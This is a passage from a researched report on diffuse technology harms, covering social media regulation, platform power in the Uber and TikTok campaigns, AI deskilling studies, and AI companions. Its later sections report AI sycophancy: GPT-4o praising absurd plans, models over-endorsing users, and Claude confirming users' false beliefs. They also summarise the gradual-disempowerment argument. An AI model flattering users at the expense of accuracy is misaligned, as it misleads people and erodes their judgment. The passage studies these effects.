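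Opinion about social media's effect on teenagers did change, but later. The share of American teenagers who told Pew that social media mostly harms people their age rose from 32% in 2022 to 48% in autumn 2024. Those years included the Surgeon General's warning, the states' lawsuit, Haidt's book and many of the school bans. Only 14% thought social media mostly harmed them personally, up from 9%. Most of the teenagers who thought it mostly harmed their peers therefore did not think the same of themselves, and had presumably learned of the harm by watching or listening to others.

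In Australia, support for the age limit grew after politicians took it up. YouGov found 61% in favour in August 2024 and 77% in November, and the prime minister announced plans for a national limit between the two polls. Much of the pressure for the law came from parents, campaigners and politicians rather than from users who had noticed a harm, and some of the public demand came after the decision to act.

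### Children's harms and adults' time

Almost all of these measures protect minors. Australia's rule covers children under 16, the school bans cover pupils, and Meta's new limits cover users under 18. Yet researchers ran the best experiments on adults, so they have the least experimental evidence about the group that faces the strictest rules.

Focusing on children is not necessarily a mistake, because they are less able to judge a product and a society may reasonably protect them before it has proof. But this focus has done little to address adults' lost time and attention since 2019, when Senator Josh Hawley proposed a law against infinite scroll and autoplay that would also have set a default limit of 30 minutes a day for users of every age. The bill never came to a vote. A milder version, restricted to minors, is now part of an $18 billion settlement. Europe is a partial exception, because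 the European Parliament called in 2023 for rules on addictive design that would protect all consumers.

Adults do get attention when a company has deceived them. New Mexico won its $25 billion penalty after a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data and its handling of hate speech. Adults who scroll for too long have a harder time complaining, because most people regard scrolling as their own choice. In the Kaspersons' terms, this is an ideological hazard. Many adults worry about their own phone use, but they seem to treat it as a private failing.

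### Explaining outcomes afterwards

Critics often object that the social amplification framework can explain any outcome after the fact. If the leak had changed nothing, one could have said that the stations attenuated it. Kasperson and colleagues conceded in 1988 that they had no full theory and that only time would show whether such a theory could predict public reactions.

They also denied that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the public's response to hazards such as radon as possible underestimation. Psychologists who doubt that social media do much harm can describe the past five years as amplification of a small risk, and Haidt can describe them as the end of a long attenuation. The framework allows both accounts, and only evidence about the harm itself can decide between them.

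Defenders of the social amplification of risk framework reply that it is meant to organise research and that its parts can be tested. A 1992 analysis of 128 hazard events by Ortwin Renn, Roger Kasperson and three colleagues found that the number of people exposed had more influence on perceived risk and on the potential for public mobilisation than the number killed or injured. But every case was an event, so the study could not show why some hazards never produce one. To study attenuation, researchers would have to start from a list of known harms and see which received coverage.

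The framework suggests that the time adults lose to social media will stay a minor public issue, however many trials researchers publish, until a leak or a lawsuit gives reporters something to cover. If a government restricted infinite scroll for adults because of the trials alone, that would count against the framework.

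## When users take the company's side against regulators

Suppose reporters did cover the time that adults lose to infinite scroll, and a legislator proposed a limit. Somebody would still have to campaign for the bill, and each user might gain too little from it to bother. Some users might campaign against it because they expect the limit to make the app worse.

### Why hardly anyone campaigns for a small gain

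In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups usually fail to organise around a shared interest. Everyone in the group benefits from a success whether or not they helped, and one person's help makes almost no difference, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

Suppose a rule would be worth $5 a year to each of 100 million users and would cost the company $300 million a year. Users would gain $500 million in total, more than the company would lose, so the rule is worth having. If one user spent an evening, valued at $30, writing to legislators, it might raise the rule's chance of passing by one in a million. The expected benefit would be $500 for users as a group, but only a two-thousandth of a cent for that user. The company would profit from spending anything less than $3 million on a campaign that cut the rule's chance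 of passing by one percentage point.

Olson allowed for exceptions, such as small groups and organisations that people join for other benefits, but he counted consumers among the "forgotten groups" that suffer in silence. Users facing a diffuse harm are in a worse position than those in the example, because few could tell that the rule was worth even $5 to them.

Some rules of this kind pass anyway. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The examples in the table come from Stanford GSB's teaching note *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

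| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs spread** | Client politics (river and harbour projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

A limit on infinite scroll would belong in the top right of Wilson's grid, since a few companies would bear the cost and millions of users would each gain a little. Wilson thought such a policy needs an entrepreneur, someone who draws attention to the issue on behalf of people who have not organised, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. Australia's social media age limit had several such advocates, including a state premier.

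### Convenience as political power

Users are at worst passive in Olson's account, but the political scientists Culpepper and Thelen (2020) argue in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* that they can be a company's best defence. Businesses ordinarily influence politicians by lobbying and giving money, or because politicians fear that they will invest elsewhere. Politicians also hesitate to interfere with a large platform that their own voters use every day, an advantage that Culpepper and Thelen call platform power. People both love Amazon and Google and depend on them. By contrast, they depend on their electricity company but do not love it, so they want the state to keep it in check, and they love Lego but could manage without it.

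A diffuse harm strengthens this alliance. If the rule in the example also made the app more annoying to use, and each user valued that annoyance at $2 a year, each would still come out $3 ahead but might notice only the annoyance. The company can then make protest nearly effortless by putting a button in the app. Even one tap isn't worth the trouble by Olson's arithmetic, so the people who tap must be acting out of irritation or loyalty. Those motives are enough when protesting takes a few seconds.

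Culpepper and Thelen expect users to stop siding with the company when a dispute sets their interests directly against the company's, as when people learned in 2018 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data. They expect the same when an event leads people to think as citizens, who care about taxes or elections, instead of as consumers. They also expect platform power to be weaker against courts and independent regulators, who do not need votes, and in places where a company's customers do not live. For example, New York restricted Airbnb, and most of Airbnb's guests could not vote there.

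Culpepper and Thelen's evidence on public opinion is weaker than their case studies. They cite a 2018 survey in which 56% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, while 39% wanted the government to do it. But people may fear government censorship without trusting companies in general. When Consumer Reports surveyed 3,219 American adults in 2020, about six in ten supported government regulation of online platforms. The two findings are compatible, since Culpepper and Thelen accept that consumers have little reason to oppose a rule that doesn't change the service.

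### Uber's two fights in New York

In July 2015, New York's City Council was preparing to vote on a bill that would have capped the growth of companies such as Uber at 1% a year. Uber added a "De Blasio's Uber" tab to its app, named after the mayor who backed the bill. According to The Washington Times (2015), the tab showed riders the delays that Uber said the cap would cause and asked them to email the mayor and the council. In August, the sociologist Edward Walker wrote that officials had received 17,000 emails. The city dropped the bill just before the vote and agreed to study traffic for four months instead (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Uber wins round 1 in fight with NYC mayor*).

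Uber backed up the riders' emails with paid television advertisements, robocalls and mass mailings, and Governor Andrew Cuomo came out in its favour on the day the city backed down. The 17,000 emails amounted to one for every 500 residents in a city of about 8.5 million, and they may have mattered mostly as a sign of what other riders would think if their cars stopped coming. The mayor's approval ratings fell that summer, and one of his aides attributed much of the fall to Uber's campaign, according to Fortune (2015).

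Three years later the council tried again. Herskovitz (2018) reported that Uber emailed nearly five million New Yorkers to warn of higher prices and longer waits, but the council froze new licences for a year, by 39 votes to 6. WRAL's *3 Years Ago, Uber Beat Back a Cap on Vehicles. What's Changed?* lists what was different. The city had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles, up from 63,000. At least six taxi drivers had killed themselves within a few months, and friends and relatives blamed the difficulty of earning a living among so many cars. Corey Johnson, the council's speaker, had opposed the cap in 2015 and now led the effort to pass it.

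This fits the idea that people can stop thinking as consumers, because the argument had moved from waiting times to drivers' livelihoods while ride-hailing stayed popular. It is not a clean test, though, because Uber attacked the mayor less fiercely than before and Cuomo did not oppose the cap. Johnson also kept pointing out that the number of cars on the road would not fall, which left riders with less to fear.

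The order of events in New York is a common one. Pollman and Barry (2017) use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for businesses that plan on changing the law. Such a company may start in a legal grey area, grow "too big to ban" and call on its users when officials react. This strategy works well when a product's harm is slow, even if nobody intends it, because the product can gain millions of users before researchers have any evidence to show a regulator.

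### What riders asked for

*By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2024) compared American states between 2012 and 2019, when most of them were deciding whether to legalise ride-hailing. After adjusting for factors such as taxi protests and which party controlled the state, it found that legalisation was more than four times as likely where the companies had asked users to petition the state government.

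But those states also had rules about 75% stricter, measured by how many of four safety measures they required, all of which the companies opposed: extra insurance, fingerprint checks, commercial licences and yearly vehicle inspections. Ordinary lobbying was associated with both legalisation and looser rules. The companies seem to have concluded that lobbying served them better, since their petitions peaked in 2015 and then declined while they kept hiring lobbyists.

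Wen and colleagues do not claim that the petitions caused the strict rules. Companies may have turned to their users in states where they were already in trouble. But the petitions were linked with stricter rules only where users could edit the company's draft message, which suggests that riders had some influence of their own. Some may have asked for the service to be made safer as well as legal. They knew about the danger because newspapers had reported assaults by drivers. Users who have not noticed a harm would not know to mention it when editing the company's message.

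### TikTok's call to Congress

On 7 March 2024, a committee of the US House of Representatives was considering a bill to bar TikTok from American app stores unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok showed users a notice warning of a "total ban", asked for their ZIP codes and gave them a link to call their representative. So many people called that some offices turned off their phones, according to Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024). The committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that afternoon.

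Users made the calls TikTok asked for, but this helped the bill's supporters, who had argued that a foreign adversary could use the app to influence American politics and now had an example. Raja Krishnamoorthi, one of the sponsors, said in CBS News' *TikTok told users to contact their representatives* that most of the notices had gone to children, some of whom called to ask what Congress was. He may have been guessing about the proportion, because his own committee's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Issue Statement on TikTok's Intimidation Campaign* (2024) referred to "an unknown number of users". Aides described members as livid, but the calls did not necessarily change the result, since the bill already had support from both parties and the White House.

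President Biden signed the law in April, but TikTok is still available because Donald Trump put off enforcing it once he was back in office and backed a deal that Pew Research Center (2026) dates to January 2026. Trump had tried to force a sale in 2020 but later turned against a ban. A politician who rescues an app can hope for its users' gratitude, so platform power may still have worked through Trump's political calculations rather than through the calls.

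In 2015, Facebook urged people in India to tell the telecoms regulator that they supported Free Basics, its free but restricted set of internet services. Culpepper and Thelen recount that officials accused the company of turning a consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". The regulator ruled against Facebook in February 2016, despite the company's $45 million publicity campaign.

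In Denmark, opponents of Uber reached the public before the company did. The country's largest union paid for comic videos in which a man praises Uber until his colleagues, or his mother-in-law in a nursing home, point out the harm untaxed fares do to the welfare state. The videos drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber left in 2017, blaming new taxi rules.

### Do users oppose regulation more than other people?

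Age by itself evidently does little to explain the gap between TikTok users and non-users in opposition to a ban, even though users are young and young adults dislike bans on apps. In a YouGov (2024) survey of 5,434 American adults, 50% of TikTok users under 30 opposed a ban, as did 51% of users aged 65 or older. Among non-users, those under 30 were only slightly more opposed than those between 30 and 65.

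Opposition to a TikTok ban also rose with use of the app. The table gives results from an ABC News/Ipsos poll of 2,260 adults, described in *More people support than oppose a TikTok ban* (Sousa and Langer, 2024).

| | Share of adults | Oppose a forced sale | Oppose a ban if there is no sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 12% | 75% | 84% |
| Occasional users | 10% | 51% | About 67% |
| All adults | 100% | 46% | 44% |

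Politics is harder to rule out, because neither poll compares users and non-users of the same age and party, but it probably cannot explain the whole gap. Democrats split about evenly on a ban and Republicans mostly supported one, so if views depended only on party, an all-Democratic group would be about 50% opposed, well below 84%. Young Democrats may oppose a ban more than either young people or Democrats in general, which would explain some of the remaining gap.

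People who distrust TikTok may never install it, so none of this proves that using the app turns people against regulating the company. The closest experimental evidence is a study in Japan, cited by Culpepper and Thelen, in which prompting people to think of themselves as consumers raised support for free trade by up to 9% compared with a control group.

Frequent and occasional users together accounted for about 17 of the 44 percentage points of opposition to the ban, so most of it came from people who rarely or never opened the app. These people had little or no convenience to protect and may have objected on principle, for instance to the government closing a place where people speak.

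A ban is also the most extreme kind of regulation, and users who reject it may accept something milder. Most TikTok users in the campus experiment would have paid for everyone to take a four-week break from the app, and many frequent AI users want more regulation of AI. The TikTok polls therefore show that users resist losing a product, but not that they resist oversight.

Even the ban's supporters were more concerned about data security than about a diffuse harm. In a Pew Research Center survey published in March 2025, more than 80% of supporters in both parties called data security a major reason for their view, while fewer than half said the same of the time people spend on TikTok.

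### Which products have users who will fight

How often people use a platform seems to matter a great deal, judging by the gap between TikTok's frequent and occasional users. Infrequent use may also be part of Airbnb's trouble. Culpepper and Thelen stress that its guests vote elsewhere, but most people also book a holiday flat only a few times a year and seldom have a reason to think about the rules in between.

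Users must also be able to picture what they would lose. Uber helped its riders do this by showing them a map with hardly any cars on it. In the ABC News/Ipsos poll, occasional TikTok users were much less opposed to a forced sale, which would have kept the app running, than to a ban.

What users lose also has to be hard to replace. New York's 2015 bill covered Lyft as well as Uber, so riders could not have escaped it by switching apps. TikTok creators can post short videos on other apps, but they cannot take their audience with them. Some people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o felt that no other model could replace it. This suggests that a rule covering a whole industry, though fairer to the companies, may anger more users than a rule for one firm whose rivals offer much the same thing.

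These features come from a handful of well-known disputes, and nobody has checked them against the many rules that passed without users noticing. If they hold, a limit on infinite scroll would meet some resistance, because adults use these apps daily and would notice each time the feed stopped. But they would keep the app, their friends and their videos, so the limit should provoke much less anger than a ban. A default limit that adults could switch off would give them even less to object to, although the heaviest users might be the first to switch it off.

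## AI assistants: lost skills, flattery and delegated decisions

An infinite feed takes up its users' time, but an AI assistant mostly saves time by drafting a letter, fixing code or explaining a tax form. Its possible harms also differ. People may lose skills they no longer practise, be told they are right when they are wrong, or let the assistant settle questions they would have done better to think through themselves. For some of these harms, researchers have compared what users believed was happening with what actually happened.

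### Learning with the answers at hand

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Classes differed only in what students could use while practising. Some had just their books and notes, some had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, and some had GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor used the same model as GPT Base, OpenAI's GPT-4, but was given the correct solutions and instructed to give hints instead of answers.

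| Help during practice | Practice score (of 100) | Exam score (of 100) | What students believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 | (comparison group) |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | They had learned no less and done no worse |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | They had done better on the exam |

The GPT Base students did about 0.2 SD worse on the exam than students who had practiced without AI, and they did not notice. The GPT Tutor students did no better than those who had practiced without AI, but thought they had. Both groups answered the survey just after the exam, but they could not see how they would have done if they had practiced without AI.

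When the researchers asked GPT Base outright for the answer to each exercise, it was right only 51% of the time. But its mistakes do not seem to explain the lower exam scores, because students did not do clearly worse on exam questions that matched the exercises it got wrong. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students relied on it instead of thinking through the exercises. If so, today's models could do as much damage as GPT-4 did, even though they rarely get school mathematics wrong.

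The exam came at the end of the same 90-minute session, so the experiment did not test whether the loss lasts. Help from AI can also increase learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Those with ChatGPT's hints learned more than those with none, and learning gains did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hint.

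Adults learning a skill for work were somewhat more aware of what they had missed. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python package none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including the complete solution. On a 27-point quiz afterwards, the people who'd had the assistant scored about 4 points (0.74 standard deviations) lower. They were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

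The programmers with AI also reported learning less than the others, so enjoying the work and finding it easier had not completely hidden the loss from them. But Shen and Tamkin compared group averages on a seven-point scale, which cannot show whether any of these programmers realised how much less they had learned.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot:

| Approach | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
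|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

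These groups are very small, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was removed.

It is harder to tell whether such losses build up over years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice patterns suggested AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to the rosters of two elite contests that forbid AI. Elite programmers may use AI to supplement their practice, and others to replace it. Most workplaces keep no comparable record of practice and improvement. *Toward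 Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that usage data show what people produce with AI but not what they are learning to do without it, and that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Doctors who already had the skill

Experts have less to learn, but they may get out of practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and the doctors used it for only some patients. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the software.

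The study did not report whether the doctors noticed the drop, but they could hardly have seen it in their own results. Each performed about 34 unassisted colonoscopies after the software arrived. With the drop, a doctor would find adenomas in about eight of those 34 patients instead of ten, and chance alone often causes a difference that large.

However, the two periods were not randomly assigned, and their patients differed somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that changes over time or between seasons could also explain the drop. A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had such software, while they used it and after they stopped using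 it. Six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. For seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's before-and-after difference was statistically significant.

For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian estimate rules out as large a drop in the odds of finding a polyp as in the Polish study, but not a smaller drop. The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, so they may have become less attentive in a way that wears off once the software is gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this explanation. The loss would then be temporary, but that would not help patients in a clinic that keeps using the software for only some of them.

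### Feeling faster

People can also misjudge what an assistant does for them today. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed AI had shortened them by 20%.

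The tools have since improved, and the slowdown has probably gone. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect, but both probably understate the gain. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, participants held back work they expected AI to speed up. Many also now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret.

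Programmers' expectations may also be partly right. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. METR still warns that reports of very large speedups can be quite unreliable. The 2025 result is therefore no longer a guide to how much AI helps programmers, but it shows that people can misjudge even the direction of an effect on work they do every day.

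Someone may also be right about a personal gain but overlook the burden on colleagues. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), the analytics company Faros AI tracked 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams and found that individual gains had persisted up to May 2026. But time spent reviewing code, bugs per programmer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than those gains. These growth rates don't show whether the problems outweigh the gains, since a rare problem may double and still matter less than a small rise in output. But they suggest that programmers who judge AI by their own output see only part of its effect.

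### Which lost skills matter

Most people would not mind losing a skill if the tool that replaced it were reliable and always available. Few drivers miss reading paper maps. AI tools can also bring large benefits. Shen and Tamkin cite earlier trials in which AI helped call-centre workers resolve 15% more problems and consultants complete 12% more tasks. The least experienced workers, who have the most left to learn, often gained the most.

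The colonoscopy results allow a rough comparison of gain and loss. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of 8 percentage points. Suppose that the Polish loss of 6 points in unassisted examinations is real. If a clinic uses AI for a share *p* of its patients, its overall detection rate changes by

8*p* − 6(1 − *p*)

percentage points. The clinic comes out ahead if it uses AI for more than about 43% of patients, and does best if it uses AI for all of them. (Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that unassisted examinations in earlier trials were worse because doctors had got used to AI. In that case the true gain is smaller than 8 points and the threshold is higher.) A loss of skill is therefore most costly where people use a tool often enough to get out of practice but still have to manage without it fairly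 often.

Even a tool that is always available makes mistakes, and someone has to catch them. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the groups differed most on debugging, probably because the people without AI had run into and fixed more errors. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did their research, argues that people will need such skills to oversee AI in high-stakes work. As AI improves, checking routine code by hand will matter less, since another AI system can do much of it. But anyone deciding whether to trust either system still needs to understand what the code is for.

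Basic skills also matter because people build other skills on them. A student who never learns to set up an equation will struggle in physics even if an assistant can solve every equation, since the student has to recognise which equation to ask for. This is a reason to worry more about schoolchildren than about an accountant who has stopped doing long division.

### How approval turns into agreement

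An assistant can also teach people things that are false. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, and it comes partly from how companies train assistants. In a common method, people choose the better answer from each of many pairs. The company trains a second model, called a preference model, to score new answers by predicting these choices. The company then adjusts the assistant to give answers that score highly.

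Even a slight taste for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally accurate and raters choose the more agreeable one 55% of the time. In the usual statistical model, its score is higher by

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Training then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.20/*k*), where *k* is the strength of a penalty for straying from the assistant's original behaviour. If *k* is 0.1, an assistant that used to give each answer half the time will give the agreeable one 88% of the time after training. A preference too slight for any rater to notice is enough to cause this, so the raters need not have been vain or careless.

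Companies use other training signals as well, partly to prevent this, but the balance can fail. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users were soon posting examples of it praising absurd business plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users in a trial had liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

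In this case users did notice, and their complaints worked within days. But the flattery was extreme and appeared overnight, so they could compare the new model with the one they had used the week before. They would have had no such comparison if the assistant had always been a little too agreeable.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied this milder kind and found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

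People who are sure they were right will not complain that an assistant agreed with them. A friend who never got an apology might object, but may not know that an assistant was involved. Still, the experiments measured what participants intended soon after reading or chatting. Some may have apologised later, and people get flattery from friends as well as from assistants.

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 people in the United States scenarios, most based on reported incidents, in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Participants widely knew about failures that show up in an answer, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that start with the developers' choices, such as how a company collects and uses data. Training on user approval is also a developer's choice, so many users may see a flattering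 answer without suspecting that ratings like theirs helped to produce it.

Li and colleagues left AI's demand for resources out of their survey because it usually does not show up in a single exchange with a chatbot. That is a sensible rule for writing scenarios, but it also excludes any other harm that builds up over hundreds of ordinary exchanges. The survey is therefore a better guide to what people know about AI's mistakes than to what they know about its slow effects.

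### Letting the assistant decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how real conversations with an AI assistant might weaken users' judgment. It comes from Anthropic, which sells the assistant studied, Claude. The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025, looking for those that could give users false beliefs, replace users' own moral judgments, or lead them to act against their values. In one typical pattern, a user asked what to write to a romantic interest, sent Claude's words more or less unchanged and came back for the next message.

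Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually flattered them by confirming what they already thought, for instance that relatives or the police were conspiring against them. It seldom invented facts. Users tended to ask for the confirmation and then build on it.

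To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues turned to a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down:

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs up, compared with average |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk to the user's beliefs, judgments or actions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
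| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Lower |

People who believe an assistant's false claim cannot object to it, because they think it's true. Users did object to some messages they had sent on Claude's advice, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify these cases, so low ratings were almost inevitable. People who sent a message that was wrong for them and never realised it would not appear in the table's last row.

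The estimates for the rarest cases are also the least certain. Claude's classifications fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. If Claude had wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a user who handed over one small decision a day for a year. A gradual loss of judgment could be more common than the study suggests, or it could barely occur at all.

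Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models encouraged such answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over and used the preference model to choose among up to 32 answers to each. Choosing the highest-scoring answer did not make harmful ones much more or less common. This preference model therefore favoured flattery less than raw user ratings would have, but it did not reliably penalise it either.

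Among conversations that people rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the same topics. The cause may be a change in the model, in who gave ratings, or in how willing they were to confide in an assistant. Most of the conversations from December 2025 used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

### When many sensible delegations add up

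Each of these harms falls on a particular user. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over society as a whole even if nobody's assistant misbehaves. (Douglas and another of the paper's writers, David Duvenaud, also worked on the study of Claude conversations.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more kinds of work, from accounting to writing songs and advising ministers.
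2. Competition rewards those who use it, so each company or government has good reason to hand over more.
3. Economies, cultures and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As that need shrinks, so does the pressure to serve them.
4. Losses in one area make losses in another harder to resist, until people can no longer win their influence back.

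A small example shows how delegation can be good for each person and bad for the group. Suppose 10,000 residents estimate what a new bridge would be worth to their town. Each is typically wrong by 10%, but their errors are independent and mostly cancel out, so the average is off by only about 0.1%. Now everyone consults the same assistant. It halves their individual errors to 5%, but makes all their estimates 1% too high. Each resident is right to consult it, yet the town's average is now about ten times less accurate. (An error of 1% is still small, and people who read the same newspaper already share mistakes. The danger grows with the number of questions on which everyone consults the same few systems.)

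The first two steps of the argument have the best support. AI can already do many kinds of skilled work, and a firm that refuses to use it may lose customers to one that does. Sharma and colleagues add that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, they may spread even when their work reflects human values less well.

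The third step is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Several oil-rich states that hardly need to tax their citizens also give them little say. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so institutions can outlast the dependence that helped to create them. Retired people also have great political influence in most democracies, though they do little paid work. Defenders of the argument can reply that retired people live among workers whom the state still needs, and that no country has tried to run with almost no human labour.

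The fourth step is the most speculative, because it requires every means of correction to fail. People would still have votes and property, and could use AI to monitor governments and companies. An assistant that faithfully pursues its user's interests might give ordinary people some of the help that only the rich now get from lawyers and lobbyists. Even if every country had such assistants, competition could still push countries to delegate more to AI than their citizens wanted. But rivals have sometimes agreed to limit an arms race, so competition does not make that outcome certain.

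Bales (2025) gives another reason to think that separate losses could add up. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales argues that harms such as disinformation, surveillance and unemployment could interact and do much more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a country flooded with disinformation would find it harder to agree on how to respond to unemployment. The number of possible interactions grows quickly, since ten harms form 45 pairs, but some pairs may not interact and others may partly cancel out. Bales deliberately sets aside AI's benefits to focus on what could go wrong, and claims only that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough to investigate.

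People would also notice much of what gradual disempowerment predicts. Losing a job to AI does not feel like a convenience, and unlike a slight decline in judgment, it appears in official statistics. Workers who lost their jobs would have a clear reason to demand political action. They might not notice, however, that their bargaining position had weakened. A strike is a threat only while the employer needs the strikers, so if people objected only after AI had replaced most of them, they would have lost one of their main ways to exert pressure.

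## AI companions: attachment and dependence

Someone who asks an AI assistant what to write to a romantic interest may go on to ask how to feel about the reply. The assistant has then become a companion. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer characters made for companionship, but most people who turn to AI for company seem to use general-purpose assistants. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third of the British adults surveyed had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used an assistant such as ChatGPT and 5% had used a dedicated companion.

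### How many people have one

Estimates of how many people use AI companions vary widely because surveys count different things. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 4% of American adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, the figures were 7% and 20%, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, put the share at 27% of adult internet users, but it counted anyone who had used a chatbot for any of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. About a third of that group, or roughly 8% of adult internet users, considered their chatbot a friend.

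The figures for teenagers vary even more. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 and found that nearly two thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. One 17-year-old interviewed for NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) asks a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she feels overwhelmed. The JED survey's question is so broad that it would count her, although she does not seem to be using the chatbot as a friend.

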